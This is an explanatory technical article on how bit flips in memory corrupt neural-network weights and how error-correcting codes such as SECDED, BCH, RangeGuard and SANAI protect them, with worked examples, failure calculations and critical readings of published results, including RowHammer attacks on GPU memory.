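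Yan, Shi and colleagues (2019), in *When Single Event Upset Meets Deep Neural Networks*, found that image classifiers are more sensitive to sign flips in their early layers. They reason that an early error spreads to so many values that ReLU is unlikely to remove all the resulting errors. Layer size probably matters too. The worst sign flip in the first layer lowered accuracy by 28 points in a network with about 400 weights in that layer, by 4 points in one with 1,700, and by 1 point in one with 14,000.

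An error in an early layer has more chances to fade or spread than one in a later layer. The network and the size of the error determine which effect is stronger, so a rule such as "protect the last layers" needs testing on each model.

### Model size and the number of flips

A larger model spreads its computation over more weights, but it also occupies more memory and so collects more flips. Chai and colleagues held the number of faults fixed and found that the larger model in each of three families was less likely to fail. Across six separate tasks, however, the larger model was more resilient in only 7 of 18 comparisons. Those comparisons are weak evidence because simulation was so slow that each task used a single question or passage.

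They also injected up to eight faults in one run. The share of runs that went wrong, including crashes, rose from 21.7 per cent with one fault to 85.6 per cent with eight. If each fault had an independent 21.7 per cent chance of making the run go wrong, 85.9 per cent of runs with eight faults would do so. The faults seem to act almost independently, with the harm growing mainly because each new fault is another chance to hit something important.

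Wen and colleagues fixed the bit error rate (BER) instead, so larger models received more flips. They tested models of about 1 to 8 billion weights on competition mathematics and programming at BERs from 10^−12 to 10^−4, with ten trials per setting. Some of the larger models began to fail at lower rates than the smaller ones. On mathematics, the bad answers changed gradually from faulty reasoning to malformed tokens as the BER rose. On programming, most corrupted answers showed faulty reasoning up to a BER of 10^−9, and above that rate all of them consisted of malformed tokens.

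The collapse begins roughly at the error rate where the first few flips in the dangerous top exponent bits become likely. In a 16-bit model with 8 billion weights, the MLP layers hold about 5 billion, each with one top exponent bit. The expected number of flips in those bits is 0.5 at a BER of 10^−10 and 50 at 10^−8. Within that range, Wen and colleagues saw the effect of MLP errors change from faulty reasoning to malformed tokens.

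Even at the highest field rate in the previous section, data-centre memory would enter this range only if it went unrepaired for more than a week. According to figures that Wen and colleagues collected, on-chip SRAM could be in this range at normal voltage.

Their results at the lowest error rates come from very few bit flips. At a rate of 10^−12, ten trials with an 8-billion-weight model would contain about one flip in total, so some of the faulty reasoning they recorded at that rate may be mistakes the model would have made without any flips.

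### The worst single flip

Yan and colleagues looked for the worst case instead of the average. In three image classifiers with float32 weights, they flipped the sign bit, the highest exponent bit and the highest mantissa bit of every weight, one at a time. The worst exponent flip lowered accuracy by 70 to 80 points, to the level of random guessing. The worst sign flip lowered it by 28 points, and the worst mantissa flip by less than one. Almost every layer contained a weight whose highest exponent bit, if flipped, could ruin the network's accuracy.

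Such losses are hard to see in an average. In the float16 tests, almost all of the 1.3 points lost on BoolQ came from one of the 16 bit positions. If weights behave like activations, then among 16 servers with one random flip each, about 15 would work normally and one would give much worse answers to every user until someone reloaded its weights. The fleet's mean score would barely change.

Int8 makes such flips rarer but doesn't eliminate them. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Rotated Robustness*, flipped random bits in the int8 weights of OPT-125M, a small language model, at a BER of 3 × 10^−4. That is about a million times what a memory would reach after a month at the highest field rate. The model's perplexity stayed close to normal in most of the 500 trials. In 26 trials it rose above 100, their threshold for catastrophic failure, and in the worst it reached 6,442.

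They then searched some of the failed trials and found single bits that could each wreck the model when flipped. In the cases they traced, the corrupted weights all multiplied the same activation, which reached about 6 while its neighbours mostly stayed between −0.2 and 0.2. A flipped weight adds an error to the sum equal to the change in the weight times the activation, so the same flip causes about 30 times as much error at an activation of 6 as at 0.2. A large activation can therefore make the error large even though int8 limits how much a flip can change the weight.

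Bits that can each cause a collapse are very rare. OPT-125M has about 85 million weights in the tested layers, so each trial flipped some 200,000 bits. If one fatal bit caused each collapse, about one bit in four million is fatal, or fewer than 200 in the whole model. An experiment with 5,000 random single flips would have about a 0.1 per cent chance of hitting one, which is why some protection methods search for critical weights directly.

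## How do error-correcting codes protect weights, and when do they fail?

An error-correcting code (ECC) treats all stored bits alike, so it can protect the few fatal ones without anyone having to identify them. When it repairs a flip, the weight returns to its exact value and the network runs as before. However, it can handle only a limited number of flips at once. With the usual code, SECDED (single-error correction, double-error detection), three flips in a codeword can look the same as one.

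### Building the code for one weight

The mathematician Richard Hamming published the basic method in 1950. For example, the int8 weight 3 from the first section, stored as 00000011, becomes a 12-bit codeword with positions numbered from 1. The positions that are powers of two (1, 2, 4 and 8) hold check bits. The weight's own bits fill the other positions in order, from the sign bit at position 3 to the last bit at position 12.

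| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | extra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role | check | check | data | check | data | data | data | check | data | data | data | data | overall parity |
| Bit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each check bit covers every position whose number, written as a sum of distinct powers of two, includes the check bit's own position number. Position 11 is 8 + 2 + 1, so check bits 8, 2 and 1 cover it. The encoder sets each check bit so that the positions it covers, including its own, contain an even number of 1s. For the weight 3, check bits 1, 2 and 4 are 1 and check bit 8 is 0. The first twelve positions then contain five 1s, so the extra bit, called the overall parity bit, must be 1 to make the total even.

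Now suppose a particle flips position 5, which turns the stored 3 into 67. When the hardware next reads the weight, it counts the 1s in each group again:

| Check | Positions in its group | Number of 1s | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11 | 3 | fails |
| 2 | 2, 3, 6, 7, 10, 11 | 2 | passes |
| 4 | 4, 5, 6, 7, 12 | 3 | fails |
| 8 | 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 | 2 | passes |

Checks 1 and 4 fail, and 1 + 4 = 5, the position of the flipped bit. This sum is called the syndrome. This works because only position 5 lies in groups 1 and 4 and in no others. The decoder flips position 5 back and returns 3. The method also repairs the check bits, since each lies only in its own group.

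### Two flips and three flips

If positions 5 and 6 both flip, the stored 3 becomes 99. Both positions are in group 4, so its count stays even, but checks 1 and 2 fail and give a syndrome of 3. A decoder that relied on the syndrome alone would flip position 3, the sign bit, and return −29.

The overall parity bit prevents this. One flip makes the total number of 1s odd, and two flips leave it even, so the decoder can tell the cases apart:

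| Total number of 1s | Syndrome | What the decoder does |
|---|---|---|
| even | 0 | accepts the word |
| odd | not 0 | flips the position that the syndrome gives |
| odd | 0 | repairs the overall parity bit; the data are correct |
| even | not 0 | reports a double error, which it cannot repair |

The table has no row for three flips because they make the total odd, just as one flip does. If positions 5, 6 and 9 flip, the stored 3 becomes 107 and the syndrome is 10. The decoder then flips position 10, which leaves the weight at 111 with four wrong bits, and logs a successful correction.

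The decoder miscorrects 220 of the 286 possible three-bit errors in the 13 bits. The other 66 give a syndrome of 13, 14 or 15, which matches no bit position, so the decoder can at least report an error.

### How often a 64-bit word fails

Adding five bits to every eight-bit weight would increase memory by 62.5 per cent. Longer codewords need proportionally fewer extra bits, because each added check bit doubles the number of positions that a syndrome can identify. Seven check bits can identify 127 positions, which is more than enough for 64 data bits and the check bits themselves. An overall parity bit brings the total to 72 bits, giving the (72,64) code that server memory has used for decades. It adds 8 bits for every 64, or 12.5 per cent.

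The price of a longer codeword is that two flips are more likely to land in the same one. If each of n bits flips independently with probability p, the chance of exactly two flips is

C(n,2) × p² × (1 − p)^(n−2) ≈ C(n,2) × p²,

where C(n,2) = n(n − 1)/2 is the number of pairs. A 72-bit codeword has 2,556 pairs. A model with 181,740,800 weight bits fills 2,839,700 such words. At a bit error rate (BER) of 10^−5, the expected number of words with two flips is 2,556 × 10^−10 × 2,839,700, or about 0.7. At 10^−4 it is about 73. A tenfold rise in the BER gives a hundredfold rise in failures.

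For the same model, other codeword lengths compare as follows:

| Data bits per codeword | Check bits | Extra memory | Double errors at 10^−5 | Double errors at 10^−4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 62.5% | 0.2 | 18 |
| 16 | 6 | 37.5% | 0.3 | 26 |
| 64 | 8 | 12.5% | 0.7 | 73 |
| 128 | 9 | 7.0% | 1.3 | 132 |
| 256 | 10 | 3.9% | 2.5 | 250 |

Even the longest code in the table leaves very little damage. Without protection, the model would have about 1,800 flipped bits at a bit error rate of 10^−5 and 18,000 at 10^−4.

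The formula assumes that flips are independent, but the field data in the second section suggest that those in multi-bit errors usually aren't. At a BER of 2 × 10^−10, the figure for MareNostum 3 after a month, the formula gives one double error for every 140 million single ones. MareNostum 3 had one for every 63,000, a rate over 2,000 times as high. The formula works well for fault-injection experiments, which flip bits at random, but it greatly underestimates double errors in memory in service. Most uncorrectable errors in that memory come from faults that damage several neighbouring bits at once. Memory designers counter some of these faults by interleaving, which places neighbouring cells in different codewords.

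Even after the code corrects a word, the flipped bit stays in memory until something rewrites the word, so a later flip can add a second error. Scrubbing limits this buildup by reading memory at intervals and writing back the repaired data.

### A test on vision transformers

The model in these calculations is real. *Uncovering the Limits of ECCs in Vision Transformers* (Ahmadilivani, Roots and colleagues, 2026) tested SECDED on ViT-tiny and DeiT-tiny, two small image classifiers built from the same kind of blocks as language models. Each has about 5.7 million weights, or 181,740,800 bits in float32.

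The researchers simulated memory that stored weights in float32 or float16, with SECDED protecting each line of 64 or 128 data bits. They flipped random bits in both the weights and the check bits, decoded the result and measured accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They repeated each setting 400 to 1,000 times, until the mean accuracy settled to within 1 per cent.

Unprotected models lost accuracy at very low error rates. Ahmadilivani and colleagues describe a drastic drop even at 10^−8, where a float32 model has about two flipped bits on average. That rate seems too low for such a drop, because they also found that only the top exponent bit matters much, and at 10^−8 only about one trial in 18 would contain a flip there. A steep fall in average accuracy would fit better at 10^−7, where more than four trials in ten would contain one.

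With SECDED, accuracy stayed high up to a BER of 10^−5. The limit lies there because a single flipped top exponent bit can ruin the network. Each 72-bit codeword holds two float32 weights, and so two top exponent bits. At 10^−5, the formula gives 0.7 words with double errors, which leave an average of 0.04 flipped top exponent bits in the whole model. At 10^−4, it gives 73 such words, which leave an average of four. The 128-bit lines protected the models less well than the 64-bit lines, as expected from the table of codeword lengths.

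If the top exponent bit does nearly all the damage, a scheme that protects only this bit could do better than one that protects all bits equally. The alternative that Ahmadilivani and colleagues propose, MSET, overwrites the two lowest mantissa bits of each weight with copies of the top exponent bit. Before inference, software compares the three copies and takes the majority value. The two lowest mantissa bits have no measurable effect on accuracy, so MSET needs no extra memory. (Other ways of hiding check bits inside weights exist, including for int8, which has no spare mantissa bits.)

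Models with MSET alone worked up to a BER of 3 × 10^−5, three times the limit for SECDED. The vote fails only if two of the three copies flip, which has a probability of about 3p² per weight. At 3 × 10^−5, that gives 0.015 expected failures across the model, compared with 0.36 top exponent flips that SECDED would leave. Voting failures therefore probably have little to do with MSET's limit. At that rate, MSET leaves more than 5,000 other flips in the weights, including in the sign and remaining exponent bits, and their effects eventually add up.

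SECDED and the vote together kept the models working up to a bit error rate of 10^−4, where each float32 model has about 18,000 flipped bits. SECDED removes nearly all the ordinary flips, and the vote then catches the few top exponent flips that survive in words with double errors.

| Protection | Highest BER with high accuracy | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|
| SECDED, 64-bit lines | 10^−5 | 12.5% |
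| MSET | 3 × 10^−5 | none |
| Both | 10^−4 | 12.5% |

Ahmadilivani and colleagues conclude that MSET removes the need for ECC in many deployments, which goes further than their evidence. They tested two small models of the same size and flipped bits only in the weights, while ECC also protects the program, the memory addresses and the activations. Data-centre GPU memory already has ECC, so MSET makes most sense on cheap or low-voltage devices without it. Even a BER of 10^−5 is about 30,000 times what data-centre memory would reach after a month without repair, assuming the highest field rate in the second section.

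### After a double error

The hardware can detect a double error but cannot correct it, so the system usually stops the affected program. On NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs, the damaged page of memory then stays out of use until the next reset, when the GPU replaces the faulty row of cells with a spare. Stopping is the safest choice for a calculation that must be exact, but it takes the service down even though only two bits among billions are wrong.

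For weights, a better option in principle is for software to reload the damaged block from the clean copy on disk and continue. Reloading an entire 8.5-billion-weight float16 model (17 GB) at 5 GB a second would take under four seconds, and reloading one block would take almost no time. But the hardware must report where the error is and let the program run long enough to fix it, whereas the standard GPU response ends the program.

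A third option is to set the damaged weight to zero, which usually removes only one small term from a sum of thousands. Setting an int8 weight of 3 to 0 changes it by 3, while a flip in its sign bit changes it by 128. Zeroing also needs no clean copy of the weight, so it suits a device that cannot access one.

Raji, Zaree and Soroush (2025), in *An ECC-based Fault Tolerance Approach for DNNs*, tested this combination, which they call SPW. Each 16-bit weight gets its own SECDED code. The decoder repairs single flips and sets the whole weight to zero when it detects a double error. They tested it on LeNet, an early network for recognising handwritten digits, with 80,680 weights. They damaged the weights 100 times at each BER and classified 10,000 images each time. The table gives the median accuracy in per cent.

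| BER | No protection | SECDED alone | SECDED and zeroing (SPW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^−4 | 23.3 | 98.3 | 98.9 |
| 10^−3 | 9.8 | 66.5 | 98.9 |
| 10^−2 | 9.9 | 10.0 | 14.0 |

The paper's headline result is a gain of more than 300 per cent over SECDED at a BER of 10^−1. The numbers behind it are 30.9 per cent accuracy with SPW and 10.0 per cent without zeroing. There are ten digits, so 10 per cent is what random guessing would score. The ratio is large because the baseline had already collapsed, and a network that misreads seven digits in ten is no use to anyone. (It is also a threefold score, which is a gain of about 200 per cent.)

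The 30.9 per cent depends on an artificial condition as well. In that run, Raji and colleagues allowed no more than two flips in any weight, which are the cases that SECDED can repair or detect. A weight with its check bits takes up 22 bits, and at a BER of 10^−1, 38 per cent of such codewords would contain three or more flips. Without the limit, the network scored at chance. (The paper prints 0.992 for this case, which must be a misprint for 0.0992.)

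The row for 10^−3 is much better evidence for zeroing. At that rate, the failure formula predicts about 18 weights with double errors. Leaving the damaged weights in place cut accuracy to 66.5 per cent, and setting them to zero restored it fully.

At 10^−2, accuracy fell to 14.0 per cent, mainly because of miscorrection. About 100 weights would have three or more flips, and the decoder treats many of these as single flips and makes them worse. With triple flips ruled out, accuracy was 98.7 per cent, even though well over a thousand weights had double errors and became zero.

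SPW can zero a single weight because every weight has its own code, but the check bits take up 37.5 per cent extra memory. Raji and colleagues put the total hardware overhead at 47.5 per cent. The (72,64) code needs less memory, but after a double error the hardware can't tell which weight in the codeword is wrong, so it would have to zero all four float16 weights or all eight int8 weights. That would probably do little harm, since in the vision transformers at a bit error rate of 10^−4 it would zero about 150 of the 5.7 million float32 weights.

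Zeroing fails when the check misses the error. *RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) simulated Weight Nulling, an earlier scheme that gives each weight a single parity bit and zeroes the weight on a mismatch. Parity detects only odd numbers of flips. When a fault scrambled 16 neighbouring bits, the scheme missed the error half the time, and when a fault scrambled 32 bits, it missed at least one bad weight three times out of four. With a realistic mix of such faults, Weight Nulling protected language models hardly better than no protection.

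### Errors outside the memory

ECC compares data with check bits that the hardware computed earlier, so it can detect only changes that occur between that computation and the comparison. If a multiplier produces a wrong product, the hardware computes check bits for the wrong product and stores a valid codeword, so every later read passes the check. Memory ECC also cannot detect an error that a faulty adder makes after a weight has been read correctly.

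Fernandes dos Santos, Cavagnero and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Deep Neural Network Reliability via Transient-Fault-Aware Design and Training*, exposed an NVIDIA RTX A2000 to a neutron beam while it ran the image classifier ResNet44, with ECC on and off. The beam covered the processor but not the DRAM beside it, so the test measured ECC's effect on registers, caches and other on-chip memory. ECC cut the rate of tolerable silent errors, which change the output numbers but not the chosen class, by 57.5 per cent. In typical scientific programs, it cuts silent errors about tenfold.

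ECC also made the program stop 3.13 times as often. With ECC on, about 73 per cent of the stops came from the double-error alarm. Most of the silent errors in the experiment were tolerable, so some of these stops probably replaced errors that would have done no harm. Whether the extra stops are worthwhile depends on the use. A chatbot can restart, but a car that loses its vision system for several seconds may be worse off than one whose vision system gets a score slightly wrong.

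That result should not count against ECC for stored weights, where an unrepaired error lasts much longer than the on-chip errors in this test.

Turning on ECC can also slow inference by up to 10 per cent on an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation GPU (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025).

### Clustered errors and stronger codes

GPU memory has room for only 16 check bits per 256 data bits (6.25 per cent), half the share in the (72,64) code. Ko and colleagues describe two ways manufacturers use these check bits.

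One option is a SECDED code over the whole block, with a codeword of 272 bits. Its 16 check bits can form 65,536 different syndromes, and the decoder needs only 272 of them to identify single flips. It treats nearly all the others as uncorrectable errors, so the code detects about 99.6 per cent of errors with more than two flips. The 13-bit code for a single weight detected only 23 per cent of triple flips because nearly all of its syndromes corresponded to a bit position.

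The other is a Reed–Solomon code, which groups bits into symbols and corrects whole symbols. With 8-bit symbols, the same 16 check bits can repair any damage confined to one byte. But each of the 34 symbols can be wrong in 255 ways, so 8,670 syndromes now lead to a correction, and detection of larger errors falls to about 86.8 per cent. With a fixed number of check bits, a code that repairs more errors also miscorrects more. Manufacturers often choose SECDED for this reason and accept the extra stops.

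Those stops are no longer rare in very large systems. Ko and colleagues cite Meta's 54-day training run for Llama 3 on 16,384 H100 GPUs, in which uncorrectable memory errors interrupted the job 72 times, or once every 18 hours. That is only one error per GPU in about 34 years, but the job needs every GPU, so an error in any one of them stops it.

The H100's memory, HBM3, has a second code inside the memory chips, which can correct 16 neighbouring bits before the data leave the chip. It cannot correct errors caused by faults in the wiring between the memory and the processor, or by some larger faults within the chip. For example, a circuit that drives part of a row typically serves 32 bits of each read, and if it fails, all 32 may be wrong.

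Server manufacturers protect against this kind of fault with chipkill, which spreads each codeword over many memory chips so that losing a whole chip damages only a small, repairable part of each word. GPUs can't easily do the same because they fetch each block from a single memory device for speed, which makes full-device correction expensive and impractical, according to *Characterizing and Mitigating Soft Errors in GPU DRAM* (2021). The study instead rearranged the existing check bits to match the error patterns seen in neutron beams. Its best codes cut the risk of silent corruption by up to five orders of magnitude compared with SECDED, without adding check bits.

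A BCH code (named after its inventors Bose, Chaudhuri and Hocquenghem) can correct two or more flips anywhere in a codeword. Correcting two flips in a 64-bit word takes 14 check bits, or 22 per cent extra memory, but the overhead is smaller for longer words. *SANAI* (2026), a study of protection against deliberate bit flips, built a decoder that uses 14 check bits for 112 data bits, the same 12.5 per cent overhead as ordinary SECDED. It corrected every error in tests on 10,000 random blocks with one flip and 10,000 with two.

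A code that corrects two flips per codeword fails only when a codeword has at least three. At a BER of 10^−4, the model in the vision transformer study would be expected to have about 0.5 such codewords, compared with 73 double errors under SECDED. However, the decoder is more complex and slower. In *SANAI*, a design that only detects errors took up 40 per cent less area than the one that corrects them and ran 2.6 times as fast.

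Manufacturers can also make ECC circuits smaller by leaving the least important bits unprotected. Mubarik, Kumar and colleagues (2026) shrank the circuits by 27.8 per cent this way in *From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory*.

RangeGuard, by Ko and colleagues, takes the more radical approach of repairing numbers only approximately. It divides the possible values into a few ranges, gives each stored number a short label for its range, and computes the 16 check bits from the labels alone. On a read, the hardware recomputes the labels from the data. It ignores a flip that leaves a number within its range, because the label doesn't change. If a number has moved to another range, the code recovers the original label, and the hardware replaces the number with a typical value from the correct range. One version can repair two completely scrambled 32-bit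 regions in a 256-bit block, far more than any exact code can repair with the same number of check bits.

In simulations with mostly multi-bit faults, Llama-3.2-1B began to fail at a bit error rate of about 10^−10 without protection and kept its accuracy up to 10^−6 with RangeGuard. RangeGuard's extra decoding slowed a simulated GPU by 0.008 per cent. The simulations included errors in activations as well as weights, so these limits do not apply to weights alone.

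Repaired values can be quite inaccurate. In one example with four ranges, all numbers with magnitude below 2 share a range, and any corrupted number in it is replaced with 0.5. A weight of 0.01 would become 0.5, an error of 0.49, whereas setting it to zero would give an error of only 0.01. An error of 0.49 is still harmless compared with a weight corrupted to 10^38, and finer ranges reduce it. But weights can be reloaded exactly from a clean copy, so approximate repair is more useful for activations, which have no second copy.

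### Deliberate flips

All these codes rely on errors being rare and more or less accidental, but a RowHammer attacker causes flips deliberately. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar showed in 2025 that such an attack works on a GPU and that a single well-placed flip could cut a network's accuracy from 80 per cent to 0.1 per cent. NVIDIA recommended turning on ECC, which was effective at the time because the attacks produced few flips and nearly every flip was the only one in its codeword.

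This defence failed on some GPUs in 2026. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) caused between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA workstation GPUs with ECC off. The best earlier attack caused 758 per gigabyte. Flips increased about 500-fold on the most vulnerable card, and the number of double errors grows with the square of the number of flips. For codewords with 128 data bits, the failure formula predicts one double error per 235 GB at the earlier rate and about 1,000 per gigabyte at the highest new rate.

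The formula also agrees well with the researchers' counts. In the quarter of a gigabyte that they tested on the most vulnerable card, it predicts about 260 double errors and 0.5 triple errors, and they found 306 and 2. So even flips that an attacker causes seem to fall nearly at random among the codewords.

With ECC enabled, the attack on an A6000 caused about one uncorrectable error an hour. Each one made the GPU unusable until it was reset, so an attacker could keep a shared machine out of service. Some triple flips caused the miscorrection described earlier, and wrong data reached the program without an alarm. Lin and colleagues showed that an ordinary user could exploit the errors to gain full control of the system. They reported the problem to NVIDIA in April 2026, several months before publication.

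Their count of double errors depends on how the GPU lays out its codewords, and public accounts of that layout differ. Lin and colleagues assume 8 check bits for every 128 data bits, while Ko and colleagues describe 16 for every 256. The first layout cannot be full SECDED, because 128 data bits need nine check bits. If the second layout is right, the codewords are longer and double errors are about twice as common as counted, but the code would miscorrect fewer triple flips.

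The attack worked on GDDR6, the memory in workstation and gaming cards, but the study did not test the HBM in data-centre GPUs. Even so, SECDED can no longer be considered sufficient protection for memory that untrusted users can share. With a stronger code, an attacker must flip more bits in one codeword, but anyone who can work out the check bits could in principle choose flips that form another valid codeword. *SANAI* therefore makes the check bits depend on a secret key.

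## Can the check bits be stored without extra memory?

Check bits need no extra memory if they replace weight bits that the network can do without. Many weights have such bits, because the number format has to hold the largest weight in a layer and most of the others are far smaller. MSET, for example, stores check bits in place of two mantissa bits. This may still count as a memory overhead, since a designer could instead have deleted those bits to shrink the model.

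### The spare bit in a small weight

Guan, Ning and colleagues gave int8 image classifiers full SECDED protection this way in *In-Place Zero-Space Memory Protection for CNN* (2019). In each of the nine networks they examined, more than 99.7 per cent of the stored integers had an absolute value below 64.

An integer from −64 to 63 needs only seven bits, so its two leftmost bits in int8 are always equal. For example, 3 is 00000011 and −3 is 11111101. The second bit can therefore hold a check bit, and the hardware restores the original value after reading by copying the sign bit.

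Eight 8-bit weights fill a 64-bit word. If seven of them are small, the word has seven spare bits and 57 bits of data. A SECDED code for 57 data bits needs seven check bits, which fit in the spare bits. This (64,57) code corrects single-bit errors and detects double-bit errors, as the ordinary (72,64) code does, but without eight extra bits per word.

The decoder has to know which of the eight weights in a word may be large, and large weights turn up almost equally often in all eight positions. Recording their positions would take extra memory. Guan and colleagues instead retrained each network so that only the last position could hold a large weight. After every training step, they set any value above 63 in the first seven positions to 63 and any value below −64 to −64, which they call throttling. Later steps adjusted the other weights to compensate for these changes.

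SqueezeNet, a small classifier, scored 57.01 per cent in int8. Its accuracy fell to 11.54 per cent after the first throttling and recovered to 57.11 per cent after about four passes through the training data. VGG16 needed 20 passes and finished 0.01 points below its starting score. Retraining is an obstacle for anyone who downloads a finished model and has neither the training data nor the computers to do it.

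They then flipped random weight bits in ten trials per setting. The table gives the mean accuracy loss in percentage points. "Parity and zeroing" is the Weight Nulling method from the previous section.

| Network | BER | No protection | Parity and zeroing | SECDED (72,64) | In-place (64,57) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 10^−4 | 1.35 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| | 10^−3 | 21.93 | 1.04 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
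| ResNet18 | 10^−4 | 4.35 | 0.59 | −0.03 | −0.08 |
| | 10^−3 | 72.96 | 4.35 | 2.80 | 2.96 |
| SqueezeNet | 10^−4 | 9.39 | 0.66 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| | 10^−3 | 64.83 | 8.16 | 5.37 | 5.19 |
| Extra memory | | none | 12.5% | 12.5% | none |

The in-place code matched ordinary SECDED to within the noise. In theory it should be slightly better, because a 64-bit codeword has fewer pairs of bits that could both flip (2,016) than a 72-bit one (2,556), but ten trials are too few to detect such a small difference.

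Without protection, ResNet18 lost 73 points of accuracy, but its int8 version scores only 69 per cent on ImageNet, the paper's default test set. The injections must therefore have used an easier test set, possibly CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In the reviews published by NeurIPS (2019), which accepted the paper, one reviewer asked whether a table of results came from ImageNet or CIFAR-10. The comparison between methods still holds, but the losses on ImageNet could be larger.

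### Correcting two flips, and other number formats

In 2022, Lee and Yang removed the need for retraining in *Value-aware Parity Insertion ECC for Fault-tolerant Deep Neural Network*. According to Ko and colleagues, their method fits 14 check bits into each 64-bit word of int8 weights, which leaves 50 bits for data and lets the decoder correct two flips instead of one. *Harden Deep Neural Networks Against Fault Injections Through Weight Scaling* (2024) reports that the check bits replace the unused high bits of small weights and the two lowest bits of weights of 0.5 or more, which only slightly reduces the precision of the larger weights.

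Lee and Yang report that networks kept their full accuracy at bit error rates (BERs) 15.1 times as high, on average, as with the in-place code, and 122.5 times as high as with parity and zeroing. The factor of 15.1 agrees with the failure formula. At a BER of p, a code that corrects one flip fails on about 2,016p² of 64-bit words, and a code that corrects two fails on about 41,664p³. The two failure rates are equal when the BER is 1.4 × 10^−5 for the first code and 15 times as high for the second. In tests by Guan and colleagues, networks protected by the in-place code did start to lose accuracy at a BER between 10^−5 and 10^−4.

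Floating-point weights have spare bits too. Weights between −1 and 1 leave one float16 bit unused, and Jasemi, Hessabi and Bagherzadeh (2020), in *Reliable and Energy Efficient MLC STT-RAM Buffer for CNN Accelerators*, stored a backup of the sign bit there. Ruiz-García (2024), in *On Improving the Robustness Of Convolutional Neural Networks*, divides a bfloat16 weight into nine bits worth protecting, four low bits that hardly matter and three exponent bits that never change. Every bfloat16 number between 2^−31 and 2 in size has an exponent that begins with 011. SECDED for nine data bits takes five check bits, which fit in the seven free positions. The division varies between networks, so an engineer has to measure it for each one.

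Storing check bits in the constant exponent bits also protects the top exponent bit, whose flips cause most of the damage in an ordinary float. Because the hardware resets these bits to 011 after every read, a flip there can corrupt only a check bit.

### How SANAI hides a much stronger code

All these schemes store the check bits beside the data they protect and protect every layer the same way. *SANAI* protects only the fragile layers, with a far stronger code, and stores the check bits in other layers.

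To find the fragile layers of an image classifier, the software flips 2 per cent of the bits in one layer at a time and measures the drop in accuracy. It then protects layers in order of fragility until the protected layers hold a set share of the weights, usually about 20 per cent for networks that classify small images and 40 per cent for ImageNet networks. The share is also 40 per cent for language models, which use a different ranking. The fragile layers tend to be early or narrow and hold few weights. The software stores the check bits in the large, robust layers.

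In the standard setting, the encoder takes the top three bits of 16 protected int8 weights and adds 88 check bits to these 48 bits, using a BCH code that can correct any 12 flips. A code of this strength needs only 77 check bits, and the rest seem to be padding. The five lower bits of each weight are unprotected, but flipping one changes the weight by at most 16 steps, while flipping the sign bit changes it by 128. For most ImageNet networks and the language models, the encoder takes the top four bits of 12 weights instead.

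The check bits then replace low-order bits in the carrier weights. In the simplest version, the software combines each check bit with a bit derived from a secret key and writes the result into a carrier's last bit. Without the key, the stored bits look random and the check bits can't be recovered. In the main experiments, each carrier weight holds up to five check bits.

Those numbers set a limit on how much of a model the scheme can protect. Three protected bits per weight, at 88 check bits for every 48, come to 5.5 check bits per protected weight. Each carrier has room for five. If a share ρ of the weights is protected, the check bits just fit when

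5.5ρ = 5(1 − ρ), so ρ ≈ 0.48.

Protecting four bits per weight raises the requirement to 7.3 check bits and lowers the ceiling to about 41 per cent. Above the ceiling, the encoder stores the excess check bits in the low bits of the protected layers.

A code that corrects more flips can still protect less well, because its extra check bits can be flipped too. If each of the n bits in a codeword flips with probability p, the codeword has np flips on average. A code that can repair up to t flips therefore repairs most codewords as long as p is below t/n. This limit is 12/127, or 9.4 per cent, for the code described here, but only 7.8 per cent for a code that corrects 20 flips in 255 bits.

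The tests modestly support the rule. On ResNet-50 with 23 per cent of its weights protected and a BER of 12 per cent, accuracy was 77.3 per cent with the 12-flip code, 75.7 per cent with the 20-flip code, and 9.2 per cent with an 8-flip code, which has a t/n of 6.3 per cent.

### Results at very high error rates

The table shows protected accuracy in per cent. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects.

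| Network | Test | No errors | BER 6% | BER 12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 95.1 | 94.5 | 93.1 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 82.8 | 82.4 | 80.9 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | CIFAR-100 | 62.9 | 62.0 | 53.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.6 | 85.3 | 77.9 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | MMLU | 68.5 | 57.6 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU | 77.9 | 51.9 | not tested |

Without protection, every ImageNet network scored below 1 per cent at a BER of 12 per cent, and the language models scored at chance at every rate tested. Keeping ResNet-50 near 81 per cent at a BER of 12 per cent is impressive. But the main claim, that accuracy stays within about one point of normal at BERs up to 12 per cent, holds for only some of the networks. Two of the classifiers in the table lost eight to ten points, and the language models were tested only up to 8 per cent.

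*SANAI* also compares its method with earlier embedded codes under clustered errors. At an error rate of 6 per cent, value-aware parity preserved 58 per cent of normal accuracy, the best earlier scheme 94 per cent and *SANAI* 97 per cent. The error rates in this comparison can't be equivalent to those reported elsewhere, because parity with zeroing lowered ResNet18's accuracy by more than four points at a BER of 0.1 per cent in the 2019 tests, but here it lowers the same type of network's accuracy by 0.2 points at 1.5 per cent.

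A bit error rate of 12 per cent is about 400 million times what data-centre memory would reach after a month at the highest error rate seen in the field. At 12 per cent, nearly two-thirds of int8 weights would contain at least one wrong bit.

### Do the carrier layers stay clean?

By the t/n rule, a code with a limit of 9.4 per cent should fail at an error rate of 12 per cent. It survives because the main tests assume that bits flip only in the protected layers, not in the layers that hold the check bits. This exposes only 48 bits of each codeword. They take 5.8 flips on average, and the binomial formula gives a 0.35 per cent chance of more than 12, the most the code can correct. If the check bits were also exposed, the average would be about 15 flips, and roughly three codewords in four would fail.

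The assumption also changes what the BER means. ResNet-18 had 19 per cent of its weights protected, so a BER of 12 per cent in those layers amounts to errors in about 2.3 per cent of the whole model's bits.

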